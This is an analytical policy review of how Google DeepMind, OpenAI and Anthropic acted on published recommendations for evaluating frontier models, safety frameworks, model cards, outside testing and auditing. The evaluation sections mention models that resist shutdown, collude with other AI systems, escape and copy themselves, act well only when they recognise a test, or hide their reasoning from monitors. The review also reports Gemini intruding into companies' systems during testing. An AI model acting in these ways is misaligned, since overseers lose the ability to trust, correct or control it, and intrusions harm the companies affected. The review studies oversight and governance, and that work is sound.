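**Google had partly carried out the recommendation on measuring compute by the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic are rated "not done".** Google published careful measurements of several training runs in 2021 and of Gemini's energy use in 2025. It encouraged others to adopt its method, but it never accounted for a whole project. OpenAI helped with the 2021 paper and published a simple estimate for GPT-3, which falls well short of the "great detail" the recommendation calls for. A full account would have had to be public, so the lack of one counts against the labs. Ai2 produced the fullest account, though it measured environmental impact rather than FLOP.

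**The verdict on computing for academics is "done by others".** The recommendation was for governments, and the UK and the EU clearly and substantially increased their funding. The US did less, and its programme relies heavily on donated computing. The labs' own schemes help researchers test models, but the companies can change or end them at any time.

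## DeepMind and the 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks

DeepMind staff led *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), so it is a fairer test of whether the lab follows its own researchers' advice than the 2018 and 2020 reports. DeepMind's record on those reports doesn't show this, because nobody signed either one as a DeepMind employee.

Ten of the paper's 21 authors listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, including the first, Toby Shevlane, and the last, Allan Dafoe. Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain a month before the paper came out. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were at OpenAI, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities, including Cambridge, Toronto and Montreal, and non-profits such as the Alignment Research Center. Avin and Clark had also coauthored the 2018 report.

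As with the earlier reports, the authors could not commit their employers to anything, but the paper shows what DeepMind's specialists thought a responsible developer should do.

### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A general-purpose model can acquire abilities in training that its developer neither intended nor predicted, so they wanted developers to search for the dangerous ones deliberately. They proposed two kinds of test:

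- **Dangerous capability evaluations** measure whether a model could cause extreme harm. The paper lists nine abilities to look for, including cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", which means escaping control and running copies of itself elsewhere.
- **Alignment evaluations** measure whether a model tends to use such abilities harmfully. A tester might check whether it pursues goals nobody gave it, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems.

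As a rule of thumb, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm through misuse or through the model misbehaving on its own. Releasing such a model would require very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended. A model without these abilities would need much less of both, so testing for them first makes sense.

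Alignment is harder to test. A model may answer that it does not mind being shut down, but try to prevent a shutdown when it has a convincing chance to do so. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted tests in many settings and, eventually, evidence from the model's internal workings.

Developers would use the results in four ways. Before and during training, they would test smaller or unfinished models for early signs of danger, and delay or pause the run if the results were worrying enough. Before release, they would decide whether the model was safe to deploy and with what restrictions, then expand access gradually and keep testing. They would report results to people outside the company. They would also match their security to the danger, for example by isolating a risky model from the internet. Shevlane and colleagues added that even using a model internally, such as to write code for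 AI research, might require testing first.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" acknowledged that evaluations cannot catch everything. GPT-3 was already many months old when researchers discovered that it performed much better with step-by-step prompting, and a model that recognises a test may behave well just to pass it. Developers might also train a model to pass the published tests without making it safer, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Testing can also cause harm, as it did in May 2026 when Gemini intruded into three companies' systems.

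### What the paper asked of developers

Shevlane and colleagues made four requests of companies developing frontier models:

1. Invest in research on evaluations for extreme risks.
2. Write internal policies for conducting evaluations, reporting the results and responding to them.
3. Support outside research on these evaluations, by giving access to models and in other ways.
4. Educate policymakers and take part in discussions about standards.

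Shevlane and colleagues clearly asked for outside access but set no minimum for it. They suggested that industry standards or regulation could specify how long testing must last before a release, including the time outsiders get.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" was less definite about public reporting. It recommended that developers "consider" ways to report results externally, and said that a company could share its risk assessment before release with auditors, researchers, regulators or the public. A developer that showed its assessment only to a government institute would arguably have met this recommendation. One reason for the caution was that publishing results early could help criminals or prompt a competitor to rush out its own model.

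### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

A year after the paper, Google published the policy that comes closest to the second request. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had one by December 2025.

| Version | Date | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
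| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Danger thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each threshold; an approach to models that deceive their developers |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; sharper definitions; a fuller process for judging whether a risk is acceptable |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" thresholds for some risks; stronger security against misuse |

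The main thresholds are "critical capability levels". To set one, Google works out how a model could foreseeably contribute to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Google then sets a lower "alert threshold" to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually involves extra safeguards.

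Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is recognisably the system that Shevlane and colleagues described, but it is weaker in several places. It requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. If a model reaches a critical level, Google must judge its safeguards sufficient before releasing it, but not before developing it further. The main condition for further development is that the model's weights are secure enough. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers consider pausing the training itself.

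Google's rules for internal deployment depend on the type of risk. They do not require safeguards against misuse, which is reasonable because Google's own staff are unlikely to use its models for crime. For risks from the model's own behaviour, the rules also cover "high-risk" internal deployment, though Google decides what counts as high-risk.

Google wrote only that it "may engage" outsiders "where appropriate". It can also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if competitors have already made similarly capable models public with few safeguards. That may be true of a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

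### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 was a test of how Google would report its results in practice. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives the clearest chronology. PauseAI is a campaign group and an interested party, but most of its dates are easy to check.

On 25 March Google made an "experimental" version free for anyone to use, but published no safety results. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental. Fortune (2025) then asked whether the US or UK government's evaluators had tested the model. Google did not answer directly, but said it had tested the model internally before release.

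The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the public first got access. It was six pages long and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers", without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

The "experimental" defence is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper. Shevlane and colleagues defined deployment as making a model available for use, for instance in a product or through an API. By that definition, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, whatever it called the release. The model was also significant, since Google claimed that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins".

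The fuller report would also have been useful earlier. Google later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but outsiders had no evidence to check that conclusion against when the public began using the model.

On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. TIME named the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron among the signatories. In the letter, which PauseAI organised, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and criticised the card for lacking any substantive detail about external evaluations. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to:

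- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release
- name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing, with exact dates

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson told Nolan that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders check its models for safety and had checked Gemini 2.5. The spokesperson answered the question about the UK institute 157 days after the release, but did not say what the institute had tested, when, or what it found.

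The parliamentarians had a good case on transparency. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing its models, and it declined to do so when journalists asked. The case was weaker on the promise to assess risks before deployment. PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of that promise, and the report's lateness does not prove that the testing was late. The card did not mention outsiders until an addition twelve days later, which could mean that external testing began after the release or that Google forgot to mention it.

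Google also told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A governance expert pointed out that this might leave out versions adapted for particular purposes, such as cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google reported much more promptly on its next major models.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
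|---|---|---|---|
| First access outside Google | 25 March 2025, to the public | 18 November 2025, to the public | 30 September 2026, to selected partners |
| Model card | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Fuller safety report | Late June 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| Outside testers Google or a government has named | UK AI Security Institute, in August 2025 | Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, in December 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, among others |
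| Critical levels | None reached; cyber alert threshold met | None reached; cyber alert threshold met | Not ruled out for cyberattacks and biology |

Google DeepMind published Gemini 3 Pro's results for each area of risk in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set, but it completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The older set had become too easy to measure further progress, so the newer one better shows how far the model was from carrying out a serious attack alone. In tests relevant to misalignment, the model passed 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting without detection.

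The report also says that outside testers found the model could save trained people time in work on chemical and biological weapons, but was of little use to less skilled people and sometimes made them worse off. The testers rated its potential for nuclear and radiological misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. They had used an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one.

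Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named the testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm its account. On 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts testing its models, including Gemini 3. That met part of the parliamentarians' request, but the names are of limited use if readers can't tell which group produced which result.

Google's changes to its framework also make its results hard to compare over time. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, did better on some biology tasks but did not reach the alert threshold. Google had revised the thresholds in between to better reflect expected real-world harm. That is a sensible aim, since knowing the answers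 to biology questions doesn't enable someone to build a weapon. But readers who saw only the threshold results might mistake the revision for a decline in capability in this area.

Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* announced Google's latest frontier model on 30 September 2026. Access began with Fairwind, a programme for governments and trusted partners who need advanced cybersecurity capabilities. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. This staged access is close to the gradual deployment that Shevlane and colleagues recommended.

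*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on 13 October, the date on the model card. The accompanying safety report is 217 pages long. *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* (Mowshowitz) reports that Google could not rule out the model approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for information about biological weapons without safeguards. Google also could not rule out the lower tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight.

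Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. It also includes new assessments of the model's alignment and of whether Google could lose control of it. The report concludes that AI had automated some components of Google's AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. These subjects closely match those listed in the 2023 paper.

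Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the report but found many of its scores impossible to interpret. He also thought Google had sometimes compared Argon with whichever older model made it look better. Argon recognised tests much more often than its predecessors, which matters more for the 2023 paper's argument. Google avoids training the model directly against the systems that monitor its reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions from them.

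The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the UK institute also had access to Argon and was evaluating it, according to the minister responsible for AI. The public therefore learned who Google's partner was within weeks of the announcement, compared with five months for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic met the same requests

OpenAI was more willing to name its testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), it listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and cited its o3 system card as an example of where it reports their findings. OpenAI also described how it and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. This outside access was unusually useful because a rival lab has the expertise to find faults and little reason to hide them.

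But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were more capable. That is a better excuse than calling a public release experimental, since the 2023 paper was mainly about frontier models. However, CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported that the security company SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. So a model can be riskier than its predecessor in some respects even if it isn't its developer's most capable.

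Anthropic reported in the most detail. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, including 36 on frontier risks and 29 on alignment, according to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Only two pages covered external evaluations, so readers still depended heavily on the company's own tests. Outside access later narrowed in one case. In September 2026 the UK institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review, so the restriction may not have been Anthropic's choice.

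Both companies have also loosened their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must meet certain conditions to do so, including publicly acknowledging the change. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it formally tracks, five months before Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

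Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, came closest to the 2023 paper's recommendations on training. The company promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

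The serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could end up no safer. But the condition is hardest to meet when several companies are closely matched, which is also when each has the strongest incentive to take risks. The original pledge was valuable because it applied regardless of what other developers did.

The new policy is stronger on reporting. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and in reviewing them METR has challenged some of Anthropic's reasoning. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of learning that a model is dangerous, but less assurance that Anthropic will stop developing it.

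### Verdicts on the 2023 requests

**By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had partly carried out what its researchers asked for in 2023.** It had developed and published evaluations, written a policy for using them, given outsiders access and worked with governments. It fell short mainly because its account of Gemini 2.5 Pro was late and incomplete. The verdict is close, because the paper asked companies to have reporting policies but did not require them to publish every result on the day of release. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro was a clear improvement, and its report on Argon in 2026 went further.

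**OpenAI and Anthropic had followed the paper's recommendations.** Both had published policies, supported research, given outside evaluators access and worked with the US and UK institutes. The verdict on OpenAI is less secure because of GPT-4.1. Anthropic's pledge to pause was still in force at the cut-off, but the company has since removed the pledge, leaving Anthropic further from the paper's advice on training.

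## Why some recommendations were adopted, and whether the reports caused it

OpenAI's staff helped write both the 2018 and the 2020 report. By the end of 2025, the company had been red teaming its models for years, but it had never given a detailed account of the computing power used in any single project, which the 2020 report recommended. Anthropic, which didn't exist when either report appeared, did slightly better than OpenAI on the 2020 recommendations. Employing coauthors therefore can't be the main reason a lab follows a recommendation.

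### What the adopted recommendations have in common

Four features might explain the pattern: how much a step cost the lab, whether it was commercially useful, whether it gave outsiders power over the lab, and whether a law later required it. The ratings of cost, usefulness and power are rough judgments. The table leaves out audit trails and computing power for academics, which the 2020 report assigned to standards bodies and governments.

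| Recommendation | Result by the end of 2025 | Cost to the lab | Commercial use | Power for outsiders | Later legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access (2018) | All three did it | Low | High | None | None |
| Red teaming | All three did it | Moderate | High | Little | EU, for the most capable models |
| Interpretability | Anthropic and Google did it; OpenAI in part | High | Moderate | Little | None |
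| Secure hardware | Google and Anthropic in part; OpenAI unclear | High | High | Little so far | None |
| Bounties | OpenAI and Anthropic in part; Google did not | Low | Moderate | Some | None |
| Sharing incidents | All three in part | Mainly reputational | Low | High | EU and California |
| Privacy tools | Google in part; the others did not | High, since models get worse | Moderate | Little | None for the tools |
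| Measuring compute | Google in part; the others did not | Low, but may help rivals | Low | Some | EU, in confidence |
| Task force on auditing | Nobody did it | Low | Low | High, if audits follow | Illinois, for audits from 2028 |

The labs did the most on recommendations that also helped their business. A red team finds faults before customers do, and central access brings in revenue. Cost matters less than one might expect, since two labs fully carried out the expensive interpretability research but nobody set up a task force, which would have been cheap.

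One hypothesis is that labs adopt recommendations when they keep control over how to carry them out, and resist those that would give control to outsiders. This fits the adoption of restricted access, red teaming and interpretability, where the lab decides who takes part and what to publish. It also fits how labs have handled incidents, which they have mostly disclosed selectively.

Compute measurement and privacy tools don't fit the pattern of labs adopting recommendations that let them keep control. OpenAI and Anthropic controlled every part of compute measurement, but a lab loses control of the number once it publishes it, and competitors can learn from it. A lab could build privacy tools without giving anyone else a say, so the loss of model quality is a better explanation in that case.

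Some labs have also given outsiders more power than the hypothesis predicts. Anthropic let anyone attack its safeguards in February 2025, and in 2026 it gave METR employee-like access and had no veto over METR's findings. Both arrangements were voluntary, so Anthropic could end them. Control may have little to do with why the task force is missing, since the recommendation was for a "coalition" and no single organisation had to start one.

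The evidence still fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which labs adopt steps that are useful to them and that let them decide whether to publish the results. Nine cases can't establish this, particularly because the commercially useful steps also tend to be the ones that leave outsiders with little power.

Law explains little of what the labs had done by the end of 2025, because most of the legal duties began that August or later. Companies can prepare for a law before it takes effect, though, so the dates alone don't rule out some influence. Except on red teaming, lawmakers mainly legislated where voluntary action had been weakest, on incidents, compute and audits.

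### Four tests of influence

A lab may do what a report recommended without having done it because of the report. Four questions help to separate the two:

- Did the practice exist before the report? If it did, the report can at most have helped it spread.
- Did the lab cite the report? A citation shows that somebody there knew of it, though a company can add one to a programme it had already planned.
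- Did one of the report's authors run the programme? That provides a route from the page to the practice, but the same person might have done the work anyway.
- Was there another trigger, such as a law, a public pledge or an incident?

The most important pledges here are the eight voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four other companies made to the White House in July 2023.

| Test | Red teaming | Safety bounties | Auditing |
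|---|---|---|---|
| Existed before April 2020 | Yes, including at some AI labs | Only for security flaws | In other industries, but hardly for AI developers |
| Cited the report | OpenAI used its definition in the GPT-4 system card | OpenAI did, for its 2022 ChatGPT contest | No known case at a lab |
| Run by an author | Yes, at OpenAI | No known case | Yes, but at organisations outside the labs |
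| Another trigger | The White House pledges, after the first programmes | The White House pledges, before most programmes | Attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 |

Red teaming at OpenAI is the best case that the reports influenced a lab. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the teams he led had started the company's external red-teaming programme and driven its first several system cards. OpenAI first red-teamed a model with outsiders for DALL-E 2, two years after the report he had led and a year before the White House pledges.

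This is better evidence of Brundage's influence than of the report's. He had already recommended red teaming in 2018, and he may have pushed for it at OpenAI for the same reasons he put it in the 2020 report. His account is also a manager's description of his own teams' achievements. Google adopted red teaming with no known link of this kind, which suggests the practice would have spread among the labs anyway.

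Bounties have the clearest citation. OpenAI named the 2020 report as a partial inspiration for its ChatGPT feedback contest, which it held before the White House pledges. The later programmes look more like a response to those pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", and to include AI in their existing bug bounties. Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI three months after the pledges, and Anthropic explicitly linked its 2024 programme to its commitments.

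The content of these programmes also suggests that the 2020 report didn't cause them. The report recommended bounties for bias and safety, but neither the White House pledge on bounties nor the labs' main programmes mentioned bias. The report may still have influenced the pledge, since people at the signatory companies knew the idea, but no public record shows this.

The report's influence on auditing at the labs is hard to find before 2026. METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of it. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described that work as informal pilots and wrote that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluations for other auditors to use.

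The labs' pledges on embedded evaluators came within two months of the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents of that summer are the most likely trigger. In January, Brundage had argued in *The Launch of AVERI* that scrutiny of a technology usually either jumps after a deadly accident or grows slowly over decades. He based this on scores he had asked AI systems to generate, and he warned readers not to take the details too seriously. The 2026 attacks killed nobody, so a smaller shock may be enough to increase scrutiny when the industry is already nervous.

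### Where the authors went

Elizabeth Barnes, a coauthor of the 2020 report, started what became METR with Paul Christiano in 2022, after leaving OpenAI. METR is now the organisation with the deepest access to Anthropic. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she had previously worked on forecasting with DeepMind's chief scientist, and at OpenAI she tested code models for misalignment before their release.

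In *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Barnes attributed her interest in evaluations to disagreement about what current models could do. She did not mention the 2020 report in that explanation, and her work at OpenAI is at least as plausible a source for the idea.

Barnes wrote in an online comment that she had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, including its ban on criticizing the company, and had later sold all her OpenAI shares to limit conflicts of interest with METR's work.

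Three coauthors took similar ideas to Anthropic. Dario Amodei had worked on the 2018 report, Amanda Askell on the 2020 report, and Jack Clark on both. All three coauthored Anthropic's 2022 paper on red teaming, and Amodei made the company's 2026 pledge on embedded evaluators. This shows that people who knew the recommendations had the authority to carry them out, but not that the reports changed their minds. They had contributed to the reports because they already cared about the subject.

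Other authors went into government or joined different labs and evaluators. Jade Leung, a coauthor of the 2020 report, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute after working at OpenAI. David Krueger, another coauthor, was a founding research director at the institute. Charlotte Stix works at Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Allan Dafoe, who coauthored both reports as an academic, joined DeepMind and coauthored its 2023 paper on extreme risks. Any influence of the reports on their later work is inferred from their careers.

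Brundage's path is the best documented. He left OpenAI in October 2024 and gave three main reasons: he wanted to publish more freely, he wanted to be less biased, and he had already told the company's leaders much of what he thought it needed to do. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had "become too much" for him. He also wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of financial conflicts of interest.

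That admission is awkward for the lead author of a report written partly at OpenAI, though it doesn't make the report's recommendations wrong. It suggests that an employee can more easily persuade a company to do things it is willing to do, such as red teaming, than to accept independent checks. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage said that the companies "kind of write their own rules".

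Brundage went on to found AVERI. In his launch post, he wrote that readers could find clues to the institute's vision in the 2020 report, an "earlier megapaper" that had proposed third-party auditing. At least seven of the report's authors, including Brundage, Stix and Yoshua Bengio, also coauthored *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several labs have offered AVERI free use of their models, and some of its donors are current or former employees of AI companies, though not executives.

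AVERI hopes to create demand for audits without waiting for new laws. Kahn reported that insurers might require an audit before covering an AI company or its customers, and investors might want one before putting in billions of dollars. If that happens, audits will become commercially useful to the labs, as most of the adopted recommendations are.

### Three independent scorecards

Other researchers have scored the same companies against different standards. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored each company separately, agreed 76% of the time, and then discussed the scores they disagreed on.

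OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies lose marks under this method if they kept a promise privately. Several also got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound without doing anything, because they didn't generate either.

The paper also gives two different averages for protecting model weights: 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results section. Scoring Palantir 0% in one calculation and 100% in the other would produce exactly this difference, and the paper's text and tables do differ on Palantir in this way. The inconsistency doesn't affect the scores for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

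The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, and all three were in a group of seven companies that averaged 36. IBM scored 95, so a large company can disclose far more than the leading labs do.

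Changes in the index may explain part of the fall. The researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025 and added new companies. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report, and many disclosed new information in the process. In 2025 some companies, including Anthropic, did not submit one, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. The finding that companies reveal especially little about training compute is more reliable, because it agrees with the labs' own publications.

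For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven expert reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey. Anthropic got a C+ in the July edition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 respectively, on the four-point scale used for American university grades.

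Reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The survey depends on companies' cooperation, and Fortune (2025) reported that only five of eight had answered it for the December edition. The July grades cover evidence only up to 3 June, before the public knew about that summer's attacks.

Each of the three scorecards involved someone who also coauthored the ideas at issue. Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, two of the institute's seven reviewers, coauthored the 2020 report. Rishi Bommasani coauthored both of the other scorecards and *Frontier AI Auditing*. The scorecards may well be right about the labs, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among scorecards without these ties would be.

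### Were explicit pledges kept better?

Three of the White House commitments cover roughly the same ground as recommendations from 2020, which allows a limited comparison.

| Subject | Company | White House pledge: score at the end of 2024 | 2020 recommendation: verdict at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | OpenAI | 100% | Done as asked |
| | Anthropic | 100% | Done as asked |
| | Google | 67% | Done as asked |
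| Bounties | OpenAI | 100% | Done in part |
| | Anthropic | 100% | Done in part |
| | Google | 50% | Not done |
| Sharing information or incidents | OpenAI | 100% | Done in part |
| | Anthropic | 100% | Done in part |
| | Google | 75% | Done in part |

The companies appear to have kept their pledges on bounties and information sharing better than they followed the matching recommendations, but mostly because the pledges were easier to meet. A bounty could meet the pledge without covering bias, and companies could meet much of the information-sharing pledge by joining industry and government groups, without disclosing their own failures. On red teaming, Google did worse against the pledge, which listed specific risks to test for, than against the looser recommendation.

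Companies that made almost the same promises scored anywhere from 13% to 83%, so signing a pledge evidently doesn't guarantee much. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum. Meta, one of the six, scored 67% although none of its staff coauthored the 2020 report. Large developers that expect public attention may do better on any such list, whoever wrote it.

Companies can also withdraw pledges. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Still, the public can see when a company breaks a pledge, which gives pledges an advantage over coauthored recommendations. Critics could quote Anthropic's old promise back at it, but they couldn't accuse OpenAI of breaking its word on compute measurement.

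OpenAI's loose statement in 2020 that it would look to adopt "several" of the mechanisms falls between a pledge and a recommendation. The company later carried out one of the ten recommendations fully and three in part, which is arguably enough to meet that statement.

### Did the papers delay regulation or help to design it?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledged in 2020 that the gap between companies' principles and their conduct was contributing to accusations of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to look responsible without changing much. A critic could make the same accusation about the report, arguing that when employees sign an impressive list of recommendations, their company gains a reputation for taking safety seriously and legislators conclude that they can wait.

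Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. OpenAI publicised the list without committing to any item on it, and the labs then mostly adopted the items that suited them. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

Companies may also be less comfortable with research that criticises them by name. Helen Toner, who coauthored both reports, later sat on OpenAI's board. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had berated her for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

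A more telling test is how a lab responds when legislators try to make its staff's advice compulsory. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for federal rules instead. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill would probably do more good than harm. The governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI may have had sound objections to other parts of it, but the company did not support the audit requirement even though its staff had supported research on auditing.

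The evidence that the reports delayed regulation is much weaker. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* stated that verification would not be enough without government oversight, and that enforcing laws "matters greatly". The EU proposed its AI Act a year after the report appeared. Congress has not passed a comparable law, but there is no sign that legislators held back because of a technical paper on verifiable claims.

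The opposite view is that the reports supplied designs for later laws and institutions. This is clearly true of AVERI and plausible for METR. The origins of the laws are harder to trace. California's anonymised incident summaries resemble the 2020 proposal, but aviation and other industries had used similar systems for decades. The EU's logging rules probably had a different origin, since the European Commission proposed record-keeping for high-risk AI in February 2020, two months before the report.

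The report may have influenced EU law through the transparency index. Wan and colleagues list a 2020 publication by Brundage and colleagues as a source for the index's original indicators, and they say that policymakers incorporated the index into the AI Act's transparency requirements. But the publication is one of dozens they cite, and Wan and colleagues are describing the impact of their own work.

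The laws also leave out much of what the reports recommended. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, April 2026) discusses the weaknesses of California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, along with AVERI's case for examining whole companies instead of individual models. The EU's code of practice goes a little further on access, saying that developers of models with systemic risks should let outside evaluators test those models free of charge. That would help an auditor examine a model, but not the company's decisions about it.
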